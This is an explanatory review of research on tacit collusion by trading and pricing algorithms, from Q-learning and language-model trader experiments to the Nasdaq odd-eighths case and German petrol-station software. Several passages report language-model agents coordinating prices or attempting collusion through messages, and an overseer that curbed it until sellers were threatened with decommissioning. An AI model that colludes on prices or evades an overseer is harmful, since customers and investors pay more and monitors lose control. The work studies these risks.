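| Study | What each program learns from | Main source of noise | Quotes compared with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliard and colleagues | Its own profit | Asset value and clients' decisions | Much wider, less so with more market makers |
| Han, main example | Its own profit | The programs' own random choices | Wider at a high temperature |
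| Cartea and colleagues | Its own profit | Which offer wins the sale | Often wider, within limits set by the tick |
| Guarino and colleagues, basic version | Its own profit | Asset value and type of trader | As wide as needed to rule out losses |
| Guarino and colleagues, with inference | Its own profit and the market's best prices | Asset value and type of trader | Almost the same |

None of the programs in the table can remember a rival's last quote and punish it, so their wide spreads may be tacit coordination but are not enforced collusion in the usual sense. The collusion index would not show this difference. In the market of Colliard and colleagues, a monopolist would charge about $6.50 and earn 70 cents per client. Two programs charging $5 together earn 61 cents per client, which gives an index of about 0.87, near the top of the range Calvano and colleagues reported for sellers whose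 behaviour they interpreted as punishment.

Cartea and colleagues nevertheless see a gradual form of reward and punishment. If one program starts quoting lower prices more often, the other earns less at its old price and slowly learns to quote lower too. The dispute is partly about whether this counts as punishment. A program's estimates are a kind of memory because they reflect past profits, so a rival that undercuts for long enough will change them. But the program would adapt the same way if its profits fell for any other reason. A test that forces a single deviation, like Tran and Yu's, would detect almost no response, even though a lasting price cut would provoke one.

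Colliard and colleagues tested eight other combinations of learning rate and exploration for one market maker, with up to 1,000 runs for each, and none raised its profit by a statistically detectable amount. More exploration helped a program undercut its rival at first, but the rival then cut its price too, and both earned less. They also found that a forward-looking human dealer would have no incentive to keep undercutting such a program. The firms that own the programs may understand this. A firm that kept a slow learner for this reason would be deliberately choosing to avoid competition, although the program's code would not show it.

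The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Dou and colleagues restored competition between speculators in quiet markets by hiding the past price from them. Hiding market prices from market makers could reduce competition, because seeing those prices allowed the programs of Guarino and colleagues to learn to compete. Han's results with memory suggest that some information still helps market makers keep spreads wide. A rule on what programs may see would therefore have to distinguish a rival's past behaviour from the current best price, which is hard in practice because the current best price soon becomes part of the price history.

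### What one trade would cost

The results of Guarino and colleagues convert into the cost of a trade, but their asset moves by 2% on every piece of news. Dividing all the price differences by ten gives a more familiar case, in which a share worth $100 on average turns out to be worth $100.20 or $99.80 and prices move in steps of half a cent. Competing market makers then sell at $100.06, the basic programs at $100.20, and the programs that draw inferences from market prices at about $100.07.

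In the next table, every buyer pays the posted price for the whole order, market makers do not know who is buying, and there are no commissions. The retail buyer and the fund have no private information. The speculator knows that the share is worth $100.20.

| Buyer | Order | Result under competition | Added loss with basic programs | Added loss with programs that use market prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
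| Retail buyer | 10 shares | Loses $0.60 | $1.40 | $0.10 |
| Fund | 10,000 shares | Loses $600 | $1,400 | $100 |
| Informed speculator | 1,000 shares | Gains $140 | $140 | $10 |

All three pay the same extra 14 cents per share to the basic programs. For the retail buyer, that is 0.14% of the amount invested, on top of the 0.06% that adverse selection would cost anyway. The speculator loses its entire profit and has no reason to trade. The amounts in the last column are so small that the choice of learning method matters more to all three than any difference between them.

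A fund would probably do worse than the table suggests because it would have to buy 10,000 shares in pieces. In the two-client market of Colliard and colleagues, the markup was a fifth larger for a client who arrived just after another purchase. A fund could avoid some of the cost by posting its own price and waiting, but customers can't do that in any of these simulations.

The table also assumes that nobody refuses to trade. In Colliard and colleagues' market, clients can refuse, and the share who buy falls from about 45% at the competitive price to 29% at $5. For every 100 clients who arrive, clients lose about $85 in total at the higher price. Market makers gain $61 of that, and the remaining $24 is the value of trades that no longer take place.

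## Experiments with language-model traders

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge and need millions of trades to learn. A language model already has general knowledge and can trade as soon as someone describes the market to it. In principle, it could work out within a few periods that two informed traders earn more if both hold back, and how to deter a rival from abandoning that restraint. The earlier simulations are hard to apply to real firms because the programs learn so slowly, and that problem would not arise with language models.

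### Forcing one trader to deviate

Tran and Yu put pairs of identical language models in Kyle's market. Each model receives the asset's value, a record of up to 30 past periods and a note it wrote to itself, then replies with an order. The instructions are to maximise total profit, with no mention of competition, collusion or punishment.

To test whether a model punishes a rival for deviating, the researchers force one trader to deviate in a copy of the market. The forced order is either the one that would earn the trader the most in that period or a much more aggressive one. The copy and the original then continue with the same noise orders and random seeds, so differences in the rival's later orders should come from the deviation. The rival is enforcing restraint if it trades more aggressively in the copy than in the original and the deviating trader ends up no better off.

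The two markets do not match perfectly. Without any deviation, models on the researchers' own computers gave identical orders in 94–98% of calls, but OpenAI's models did so in 23–45%. The mismatch makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but does not bias them.

As a check, the researchers told some traders running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to keep to an agreed small order and to trade heavily after a breach. When the traders could see each other's orders, the test clearly detected the punishment. The rival's order rose by 0.34 units for each unit of news, about half of a competitive order. When they could see only the total order flow, the test found no clear response. Noise kept setting off the punishment, and the pair traded 39% more than agreed although neither had cheated. Theory predicts this difficulty in Kyle's market, so the tests are most informative when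 traders can see each other's orders.

### Restraint without punishment

Q-learning traders in this market moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel orders, though their profit index was only 0.46. When one trader deviated, its rivals did not react, and it earned an extra 23% of one period's competitive profit. Programs that ignored future profits, and so could not be deterred by punishment, restrained their orders even more. Tran and Yu attribute the restraint to over-pruning bias, because it disappeared when programs also learned from what other orders would have earned. Noise traders pay for the extra profit because the market maker reprices, but this adds at most about 6% to their loss.

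Tran and Yu also ran Q-learning in the quiet market of Dou and colleagues. Rivals there did respond to a deviation, but too weakly to stop the deviator from gaining about 1% of a period's profit.

The researchers then trained small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning against copies of themselves. In a noisy market, two of the three sizes learned to order exactly the number given as the asset's value. The smallest model earned about 15% more than competitors would, which was statistically indistinguishable from a cartel's 12.5%. But it placed the same orders when it had no rival and did not respond to deviations. A separate run with half as much noise produced the same behavior, which was far too aggressive for that market and earned only 30% of the competitive profit.

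A model trained against a scripted rival that punished large orders learned to hold back, but not to punish. Two copies of this model traded almost like a cartel, although either could have gained by deviating. A firm that trains its program against tough simulated opponents could therefore end up with one that holds back against everybody.

Models given only instructions, without extra training, varied widely. In the table, the index is calculated from orders, and noise is σ_u divided by σ_v.

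| Pair of traders | Noise | Collusion index | Profit (competition = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.5 | −5.10 | −4.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 2 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B, no reasoning | 1 | 1.07 | −3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning | 2 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 2 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Smallest Qwen3, after training | 2 | 1.18 | 1.15 |

A trader should order four times as much when there is four times as much noise to hide its orders. Qwen3-8B hardly changed its orders, which were too large in the quiet market and too small in the noisy one. Mistral-7B had almost exactly the index of a cartel, but it lost nearly four times what a competitor would have earned because its orders, though small on average, varied so widely. With λ fixed, the market maker collected those losses.

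GPT-5.4-nano placed about half the order it would have placed alone, whether it had one rival or two. It seems to have followed a rule of thumb about rivals, and it earned no more than it would have by competing. GPT-5.5 played the competitive equilibrium almost exactly, and its profit was within the margin of error of the competitive level.

In 140 tests of language models not instructed to punish, rivals showed a statistically significant response in two, about as many as chance would produce. Neither was among the 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders. Those 24 deserve the most weight because a typical one could have detected a response much weaker than that of traders instructed to punish. The test could still miss a strategy that punishes only a long series of deviations.

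Messages did not help Qwen3-8B traders either. When they could send one message per period, they mostly proposed acting together, but none made a threat. They then traded so aggressively that they lost money.

### The same loss with different causes

An index near 1 is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone is enforcing restraint, and it may not even mean that other people are losing more. When the market maker re-estimated λ in the noisy market, the index was 1.08 for Qwen3-8B and 1.68 for GPT-5.4-nano, but their profits were 1.01 and 0.95 times the competitive level. Noise traders apparently lost no more to them than they would have lost to traders who were competing.

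In other cases, coordination harms noise traders even though no trader enforces it. At the noise level where the smallest Qwen3 model learned its habit, two such traders together order exactly what a cartel would order when facing a market maker that had repriced. With that repricing, noise traders would lose 6% more than under competition, as much as they would lose to a cartel held together by threats.

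The remedies differ, however, because there is no threat to remove here. A firm whose program merely trades too cautiously can raise its own profit by correcting it, in this example by 24% of a period's competitive profit. Testing a program at several noise levels would expose many such flaws, because the index should be the same at every level if the traders are playing any equilibrium, competitive or collusive.

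Tran and Yu's clearest example comes from a market where firms set product prices. They trained one model against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When two copies of the same model competed, they charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so buyers paid about the same with either model. With the first model, neither seller responded when the other cut its price by 10%, and the cut was profitable. With the second, each seller copied the other's cut, which made it unprofitable. The second result is fragile because only four of nine training runs produced effective enforcement, and even in those runs cuts of up to 5% were profitable.

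### Sellers with and without messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models act as five sellers and five buyers trading metal over 30 rounds. Each agent could trade at most one lot per round. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the price of each trade was halfway between the matched bid and offer. The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear this market, so a price above $90 is not by itself evidence of coordination.

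GPT-4.1 sellers sold at an average of $87.71 when they could not exchange messages and $90.52 when they could. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published averages, assuming every lot in a session traded at the average price.

| Sellers' situation | Average price | Sellers' gain per session | Lots traded | Buyers' gain per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $977 |
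| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $406 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $804 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $87 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 | $107 |

Messages cost buyers about $570 per session. Only about $120 of that came from higher prices on the lots that still traded. Buyers lost the other $450 because some trades no longer happened. Sellers earned less too, so their attempt to collude failed on average. Profits varied so much between the ten sessions in each condition that the sellers' loss may be due to chance.

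The first row is the most relevant to coordination without communication. The sellers expressed some interest in cooperating in their written reasoning, but they did not price above $90 after the first ten rounds. Buyers received more than half of the gains from trade.

Prices fell when the overseer read the sellers' messages and could restrict them, and the sellers knew they could lose their trading licences. This oversight had almost no effect when a message in the chief executive's name threatened to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy margins.

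### When different models meet

Agrawal and colleagues also mixed sellers running GPT-4.1 with sellers running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The mixed groups earned slightly more in total than groups running either model alone, though the differences were within the margin of error. The published results do not show how much of the total each model earned.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) measured that division, but in a market where four firms set product prices and nobody traded an asset. The firms used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and could not communicate. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 periods. When all four firms used the same model, the average profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT firms scored low because their prices usually drifted above the monopoly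 level, where too few customers bought, and not because they competed hard.

Gemini firms always opened at the highest price, and markets containing them tended to settle at higher prices, but they did not collect most of the benefit. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, against costs of 1. The lower price won enough customers to give each DeepSeek firm about 22% more profit than a Gemini firm. Once prices had settled, Gemini firms responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about a fifth of the time.

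In the mixed market, sellers' combined profit was 0.235 higher per period than in a market of four DeepSeek firms, and customers' gains were 0.288 lower. Customers thus lost about $1.23 for every extra dollar sellers earned.

In one pairing, a seller's loss clearly contributed to a rival's gain. GPT firms paired with DeepSeek firms earned about 30% of the competitive profit, while the DeepSeek firms earned 38% more than they would have under competition. The GPT firms kept adjusting towards their rivals' prices at the wrong moments. Lee compared only cheap models with reasoning set to a minimum, so this does not show that weaker agents generally subsidise stronger ones. A test of that would pair models of clearly different ability.

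The trading example with speculators A and B has a similar structure. When only B holds back, A gains an extra $28, of which $7 comes from B and $21 from the other side of the market.

### Following the crowd or trusting a signal

Traders can also act alike because they copy one another, which doesn't necessarily raise their joint profit. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a laboratory experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

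An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn, each seeing the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In one version, the price fully reflects the earlier trades, so following one's own signal is always best. The models' stated plan was to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. They never followed the crowd, but in 9% of decisions they traded against it whatever their signal. For example, at a price of 15.52, two agents would have bought even on a bad signal. One agent's reasoning was that a bad signal still left a 30% chance of 100, making the asset worth 30. This ignored the run of sales that had driven the price down.

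In another version, the market maker thinks news is unlikely and adjusts the price slowly, so following the crowd can be profitable. If the first two traders buy, the price rises only from 50 to about 58. The third trader knows there is news and that the others probably had good signals. Even with a bad signal, it should value the asset at about 69 and buy. A model that values the asset at 30 will sell instead and lose 11 on average.

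In this version, the models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and never joined the crowd, although herding would have been profitable in 37%. When the researchers alerted them to each profitable chance to herd, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15. A firm that wanted profit would presumably give its models similar guidance, so they may not stay independent in commercial use.

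The market maker is the counterparty in this experiment and charges no spread. When models ignore the crowd at the wrong time, their owners lose and the market maker gains. If less herding also meant smaller bubbles, investors who buy late in a rally would benefit, but the experiment does not measure their losses.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), however, describe a study called *Fin-Bias* in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Language-model investors in the mutual fund experiment, by contrast, split when the best choice depended on what others would do. Models may well ignore a list of trades but still follow a written opinion, in which case a popular analyst could influence many of them at once.

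Models can also make the same mistake. Hansen and Lee changed the signal colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded the wrong way in every decision, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If many investors had relied on the older model, they would all have lost money to whoever traded against them.

### How current the tested models are

| Study | Models | Compared with late 2026 |
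|---|---|---|
| Tran and Yu, trading | Seven open models with 4–32 billion parameters, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5; smaller Qwen3 models for training | GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026; most of the others are small |
| Tran and Yu, pricing | Open models with up to 120 billion parameters, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Several generations old |
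| Lee | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek Flash | On sale in September 2026, but the cheapest from each company |
| Hansen and Lee | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Nova Pro | Several generations old |

All of these models are weaker than the best ones available in December 2026, and the results do not show clearly what a stronger model would do. GPT-5.5 competed in the trading market at low reasoning effort. In the pricing market, GPT-5.2 at high effort fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, which Tran and Yu classify as punishment, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

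A more capable trader could not easily overcome the noise in Kyle's market, but it would have more information if it could see its rival's orders. Tran and Yu calculate that a threat to compete forever after any breach would sustain a two-member cartel as long as a dollar next period is worth more than 53 cents today. None of these experiments tested a large model at high reasoning effort in a trading market with visible orders. Nor did any test language models among many information-insensitive investors, where, in theory, prices alone can reveal a deviation.

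Ren and colleagues note that most evidence on collusion and herding by language models comes from simulated markets. They also describe Alpha Arena, a contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money. Most of the models lost money over a short season, so their backers were among those who lost money there.

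## Coordination observed in real markets and the rule changes that followed

Researchers can calculate the competitive outcome in a simulation, but in a real market they have to infer it from dealers' costs, similar markets or a sudden change in behaviour. The best-documented case is Nasdaq in the early 1990s. Its dealers were people, and some of them telephoned rivals to complain about narrow spreads, so the case only partly resembles coordination without communication. But investigators obtained tapes, testimony and detailed quote records that show how the arrangement worked and who paid for it.

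### The missing odd eighths

US share prices then moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, several market makers posted buying and selling prices for each share, and a screen displayed the best of each. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that market makers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20.125 or $20.375, for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple. When every quote was on a quarter, the spread between the best buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents.

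The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later described how the convention worked. A dealer whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart moved them only in quarters of a dollar, and it could use odd eighths only if it first narrowed that gap. Suppose a dealer was buying at $20 and selling at $20.75, and wanted to attract sellers by paying slightly more. Under the convention, it could not raise only its buying price to $20.125. It had to either raise that price to $20.25 or also cut its selling price to $20.625, which risked selling shares it wanted to keep.

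Before May 1994, more than 90% of domestic Nasdaq shares priced above $10 fitted this pattern, and dealers quoted about 78% of them only in quarters.

### Why eleven dealers did not compete the spread away

The average Nasdaq share had 11 market makers, and some had 50 or more. In the simulations by Cartea and colleagues that Pastushkov describes, five dealers were enough to produce competitive prices. The Financial Economists Roundtable, in its *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (1995), doubted that dealers could sustain collusion, because there were too many of them and any securities firm with enough capital could start dealing in a share just by notifying Nasdaq.

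A dealer that posted a better price won few extra customers. When a dealer received a retail order, it generally filled the order itself at the best price on the screen, even if another dealer had posted that price. Many dealers also paid brokers to send them orders. A dealer that narrowed the spread from 25 cents to 12.5 cents therefore halved its revenue from existing customers, while most of the orders it hoped to win stayed with its rivals. In the simulations, by contrast, the lowest price usually wins the sale.

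### How dealers kept one another in line

The Department of Justice, in *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al.* (1996), accused 24 firms of fixing prices through the convention. Its investigators took more than 225 depositions and listened to about 4,500 hours of recorded telephone calls. They found no evidence that the dealers had all met to agree on the convention. The convention was at least three decades old, and no witness could say how it began. Senior traders taught it to new ones as professional conduct.

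Some dealers also enforced the convention against odd eighths. They called rivals who broke it and told them to stop, and they refused to trade with persistent offenders. The refusals hurt because dealers relied on one another to fill large orders and to get rid of unwanted shares. In one taped call, a trader's assistant spoke of wishing to offer shares at an odd eighth, and another assistant replied, "you'd give that wish up in a second to keep the spread". The pressure varied greatly from firm to firm, and the threat of it was often enough to deter dealers from using odd eighths.

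Habit and punishment therefore worked together. Quotes on anonymous systems give some idea of how much punishment mattered. On Instinet, a private trading system that hid traders' names, the same market makers quoted odd and even eighths almost equally often for the same shares. The SEC thought anonymity was only part of the reason. Prices on Instinet also did not count towards the best price on Nasdaq's screen, so a narrow quote there did not reduce what dealers earned from the public.

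Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) came closer to isolating the effect of anonymity by studying a later period, when dealers could post anonymous quotes that did appear on Nasdaq's screen. Dealers used odd ticks more often in these quotes than in quotes under their own names. That fits the view that dealers had feared retaliation. Lost revenue from the public is a less likely explanation, because the anonymous quotes affected public prices too.

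Trading programs that exchange no messages would need some other way to punish a narrow quote, or a shared habit that made punishment unnecessary.

### After the study became public

On 24 May 1994, more than 100 representatives of market makers attended a meeting in New York about Nasdaq's wide spreads. Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings two days later. Within a week, dealers in Microsoft, Apple, Amgen and Cisco had narrowed their own spreads from 75 to 50 cents and begun using odd eighths.

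The wider market changed more slowly. Of the 224 heavily traded shares the Department of Justice tracked, dealers avoided odd eighths almost entirely in nearly 70% before the publicity, but in only about 15% by March 1996. The average spread fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996.

Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, examined 67 shares in which dealers started using odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped. The change often took no more than a day, and spreads changed dramatically with it, although the cost of dealing in a share rarely changes that quickly.

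### Innocent explanations

One defence was that Nasdaq stocks cost more to deal in because the companies were smaller, younger and more volatile than those on the New York Stock Exchange. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) tested this with 472 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American exchange, since a company does not become larger or less volatile on the day it moves. The table gives the average gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best quotes, which is the investor's cost for one trade.

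| | On Nasdaq | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| 239 shares with almost no odd eighths | 25 cents | 7 cents |
| 233 shares with odd and even eighths | 11 cents | 7 cents |

If the first group had been more expensive to deal in, the difference should have remained after the move. The second group's cost fell by 4 cents, which is roughly the effect of the change of market alone. The first group's cost fell by 18 cents, leaving 14 cents that can't easily be attributed to the companies or the markets. That is a rough estimate of the added loss, and more than half of the total loss of 25 cents. When two speculators form a cartel in Kyle's market, by contrast, noise traders lose only 6% more.

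The estimate depends on the unit of measurement. Shares in the first group had higher prices, and as a percentage of price, the unexplained part is only about two-fifths of the total. Barclay also consulted for the investors who were suing the dealers.

*Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (Benston, 2007) extended the sample to 1,044 shares and reached the opposite conclusion. About two-thirds of the comparison shares already had an average spread of less than 25 cents, which had little room to fall further. When Benston removed the shares with the narrowest spreads and 21 thinly traded ones with spreads of $1.50 or more, costs fell slightly more in the comparison group than in the group without odd eighths. The difference between the groups also did not change after May 1994, when the coordination had supposedly ended.

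The first objection is only partly convincing. In shares with spreads of 12.5 cents, competition had gone as far as the tick allowed, so removing them discards much of the evidence of what competition looked like. The second objection is harder to answer, though the convention faded over two years instead of ending in a day. Benston had done work for the dealers' trade body in 1995, and an academic journal rejected the paper. He accepted that some dealers had tried to fix prices but doubted that they had succeeded.

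Others attributed the pattern to people's natural preference for round numbers. Cornerstone Research's *In re NASDAQ Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation* reports that consultants for the dealers considered collusion "extraordinarily unlikely" to explain the pattern. But a general preference would also have appeared on Instinet, and it did not.

Market structure is a stronger explanation. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to the practice of sending orders to a chosen dealer regardless of its quote. Kandel and Marx (1997) showed in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* that when prices move in fixed steps, competition need not reduce the spread to dealers' costs. The Financial Economists Roundtable, though sceptical of collusion, also concluded that Nasdaq spreads were wider than costs could explain.

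As Barclay noted, captive orders and collusion can reinforce each other, because a large dealer with many captive customers has the most to lose from a small rival's narrow quote. The tapes show that some dealers punished such quotes, but not how much of the 14 cents would have disappeared if the calls had stopped while orders remained captive.

The convention also cannot explain why spreads grew, because it was already decades old. The average spread rose from 22.6 cents in early 1989 to 36.9 cents in May 1992, according to an internal memorandum from the dealers' trade body quoted by the Department of Justice. Benston notes that from June 1988 the SEC required dealers to accept small orders automatically at their posted prices. This exposed them to fast traders who spotted outdated quotes, so part of the increase may have been compensation for adverse selection.

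### What the cases settled

None of the cases ended in a verdict. The 24 firms in the Department of Justice's settlement admitted no wrongdoing but promised not to agree on quotes and not to harass or boycott dealers who narrowed spreads. They also had to record and review a sample of their traders' calls. Under the settlement, parallel conduct alone was not a violation, so dealers that kept spreads wide without contacting each other would have complied.

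The SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, the trade body that supervised Nasdaq, for failing to investigate. The association committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement. The SEC also wrote that the convention had harmed investors whether or not it came from explicit collusion.

Investors sued separately, and 37 dealers paid $1.027 billion. The opinion approving the settlement, *In re Nasdaq Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation* (Sweet, 1998), covers trades in 1,659 securities between May 1989 and May 1994. The investors' lawyers were fairly confident they could prove that the dealers had conspired, but much less confident they could prove how much investors had lost. Dealers argued that customers had saved in commissions what they lost on the spread. The payment was therefore a compromise and doesn't measure the loss.

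According to PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000), about 1.25 million individuals and institutions were due payments. After court-awarded legal fees of 14%, the average payment would be about $700. A typical individual probably received much less, since institutions trade far more.

### What small and large investors paid

Retail customers usually traded at the quoted prices. The SEC found that customers with orders of 1,000 shares or fewer generally could not negotiate. Institutions could negotiate, but they started from the same quotes, so the convention raised their costs too.

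The Department of Justice found that the quoted spread on Apple stock fell from 25 to 12.5 cents between May and June 1994, and that the spread customers actually paid at eight firms specialising in institutional trading fell from 18.8 to 11.4 cents. The next table applies these figures to a purchase followed by a sale.

| Customer | Shares | Saving per share | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, at quoted prices | 100 | 12.5 cents | $12.50 |
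| Institution | 10,000 | 7.4 cents | $740 |

The narrower spread thus saved institutions about 60% as much per share as it saved retail customers. This estimate covers one stock over two months, so the proportion may have been different for other stocks or periods. Individuals also bore much of the institutions' cost, because mutual funds and pension funds trade with their savers' money.

Dealers could get better prices than either group. About 85% of the quotes they placed on Instinet beat the best price on Nasdaq, but retail customers could not trade on Instinet. The convention therefore kept spreads wide mainly for people outside the dealers' network.

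### The 1997 order handling rules

The SEC responded with new rules, which took effect in stages from January 1997. One required dealers to display customers' limit orders (orders to trade only at a stated price or better) that improved on the dealers' own quotes. Another required dealers to make public any better price they posted on a private system such as Instinet. A third allowed dealers to quote fewer than 1,000 shares.

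*The Effect of the SEC's Order-Handling Rules on Nasdaq* reports that spreads narrowed and trades became more frequent but smaller. Fewer shares were available at the best prices because the newly displayed orders from individuals were small.

A retail customer buying 100 shares got the full benefit of the narrower spread. A fund buying 10,000 used up the shares offered at the best price sooner and had to pay more for the rest or wait, so it gained less and could even have lost. Patient investors gained because they could now compete with dealers by posting their own prices. Dealers lost part of their spread income.

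These results do not show how much dealers had been coordinating, because competition from customers' limit orders would have narrowed spreads even if captive orders, rather than any understanding between dealers, had kept them wide.

### Smaller ticks, larger ticks and the size of the order

Nasdaq dealers had in effect doubled the tick by avoiding odd eighths. Regulators have since changed the official tick several times, and those changes show who pays for a wide tick when nobody is coordinating. US markets cut the tick from an eighth to a sixteenth of a dollar in 1997 and to one cent in 2001. From 2016 to 2018, the SEC tested a wider, five-cent tick for about 1,200 smaller companies.

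A wider tick usually means a wider spread, but it also puts more shares on offer at each price. Suppose a share is worth $20. With a one-cent tick, sellers offer 200 shares at $20.01, another 200 at $20.02, and so on. With a five-cent tick, the first offer is at $20.05, but the larger profit attracts enough sellers to offer 3,000 shares at that price. The table shows the total amount each buyer pays above $20 a share.

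| Order | One-cent tick | Five-cent tick |
|---|---|---|
| 200 shares | $2 | $10 |
| 3,000 shares | $240 | $150 |

The large buyer gains only because the wider tick attracts new sellers. If the same sellers merely rounded their prices up, they would offer 1,000 shares at each five-cent step, and the large order would cost $300. Large buyers can also spread an order over the day, which reduces the cost of a small tick.

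Spreads narrowed after the 2001 switch to decimal pricing, which helped small orders, but studies disagree about the effect on institutions. *Did Decimalization Hurt Institutional Investors?* (Chakravarty, Panchapagesan and Wood, 2005) found that institutions' trading costs fell on average. *Tick Size and Institutional Trading Costs* (Bollen and Busse, 2006) found that costs rose for actively managed mutual funds but not for index funds. Active funds often need to trade quickly on an opinion, which is harder when few shares are available at each price.

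In the trial of five-cent ticks, the losses that Aliyev and colleagues estimated fell most clearly on investors whose small orders took the posted price. Investors who posted their own prices shared the wider spread with market makers when their orders traded, but they waited in longer queues, so some of those orders never traded.

In September 2024, the SEC voted to introduce a half-cent tick for shares priced at $1 or more whose average quoted spread is 1.5 cents or less. Other shares in that price range would keep the one-cent tick. The SEC won a court challenge to the rule, then postponed the compliance date to November 2026. Cutting the spread on an affected share from one cent to half a cent would save 25 cents on a 100-share order.

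A reform can also help a market on average while hurting some investors. Aldridge describes research on Taiwan's stock exchange, which in 2020 replaced auctions every few seconds with continuous trading. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, and their prices became more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

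### Arbitrageurs who leave one another alone

More recent evidence comes from traders who seem to avoid competing for the same profit. Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya, in *Strategic Arbitrage in Segmented Markets*, studied options that owners should have exercised but did not. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the company is about to pay a large dividend, the owner should often exercise the option first to receive it. When owners forget, the traders who sold the options keep the benefit.

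Professional traders can capture most of that benefit. Suppose there are 1,000 such options, the owners of 200 forget to exercise, and each mistake costs the owner $100. The original sellers would gain $20,000. If two professionals then sell each other 9,000 more of the same options and exercise all the options they bought, they account for 90% of the sellers' positions. The clearing house assigns exercised options to sellers at random, so the professionals can expect to receive 90% of the $20,000.

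Bryzgalova and colleagues found that professionals ignored many of these opportunities, and that about half of those they pursued attracted only one arbitrageur. The researchers interpret this as specialisation, in which each firm stays out of certain options and expects others to stay out of its own. They infer this coordination from which firms entered which markets. High fixed costs could also keep firms out, although repeated patterns of specialisation make that less likely to be the whole explanation.

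In the example, the forgetful owners lose $20,000 whatever the professionals do. If a second pair also traded 9,000 options, the professionals' share would rise from $18,000 to about $18,950, and the original option sellers would lose the extra $950. By staying out of each other's markets, the professionals spare the sellers that loss and avoid splitting the profit and paying extra fees.

### Bots that bid for the same trade

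Lehar and Parlour's *Battle of the Bots* studies a similar contest on the Ethereum blockchain. Prices on a blockchain's exchanges sometimes differ from prices elsewhere, and trading bots race to profit from the gap. A bot can offer a fee to the operator who decides the order of trades, so bots that spot the same gap are in effect bidding against each other.

If a price gap is worth $100 and two bots compete fully, the winning fee should approach $100. If both hold their bids to about $10, the winner keeps about $90, and the operator loses most of the fee it would have earned. The investors whose trades opened the gap, or whose money supplies the exchange, lose about $100 either way. Coordination between the bots would therefore hurt the operator but not these investors, unless low bids also made prices slower to correct.

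Blockchains publish completed trades and many of the bids, which makes them unusually good places to look for coordination. But the record does not show why a bot bid a given amount. A bot may bid low because a rival bid seems unlikely or because it has to pay for failed attempts. Low bids are therefore only indirect evidence of coordination. Many of these bots also follow rules that programmers wrote, so coordination between them would not show that learning programs had discovered it.

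### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The strongest field evidence on pricing software comes from outside finance. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Because they could not see which stations used it, they looked for stations whose pricing suddenly changed in ways typical of software, such as more frequent price changes.

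Stations that apparently adopted the software raised their profit margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins rose only when both adopted it. An earlier 2020 version of the study estimated that increase at 28%. If the software had merely helped stations predict demand or manage costs, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at stations that adopted it when their competitor did not.

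Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers inferred the adoption and the coordination, and could not examine the programs. Where stations shared a software supplier, the supplier's design might also have led them to raise prices.

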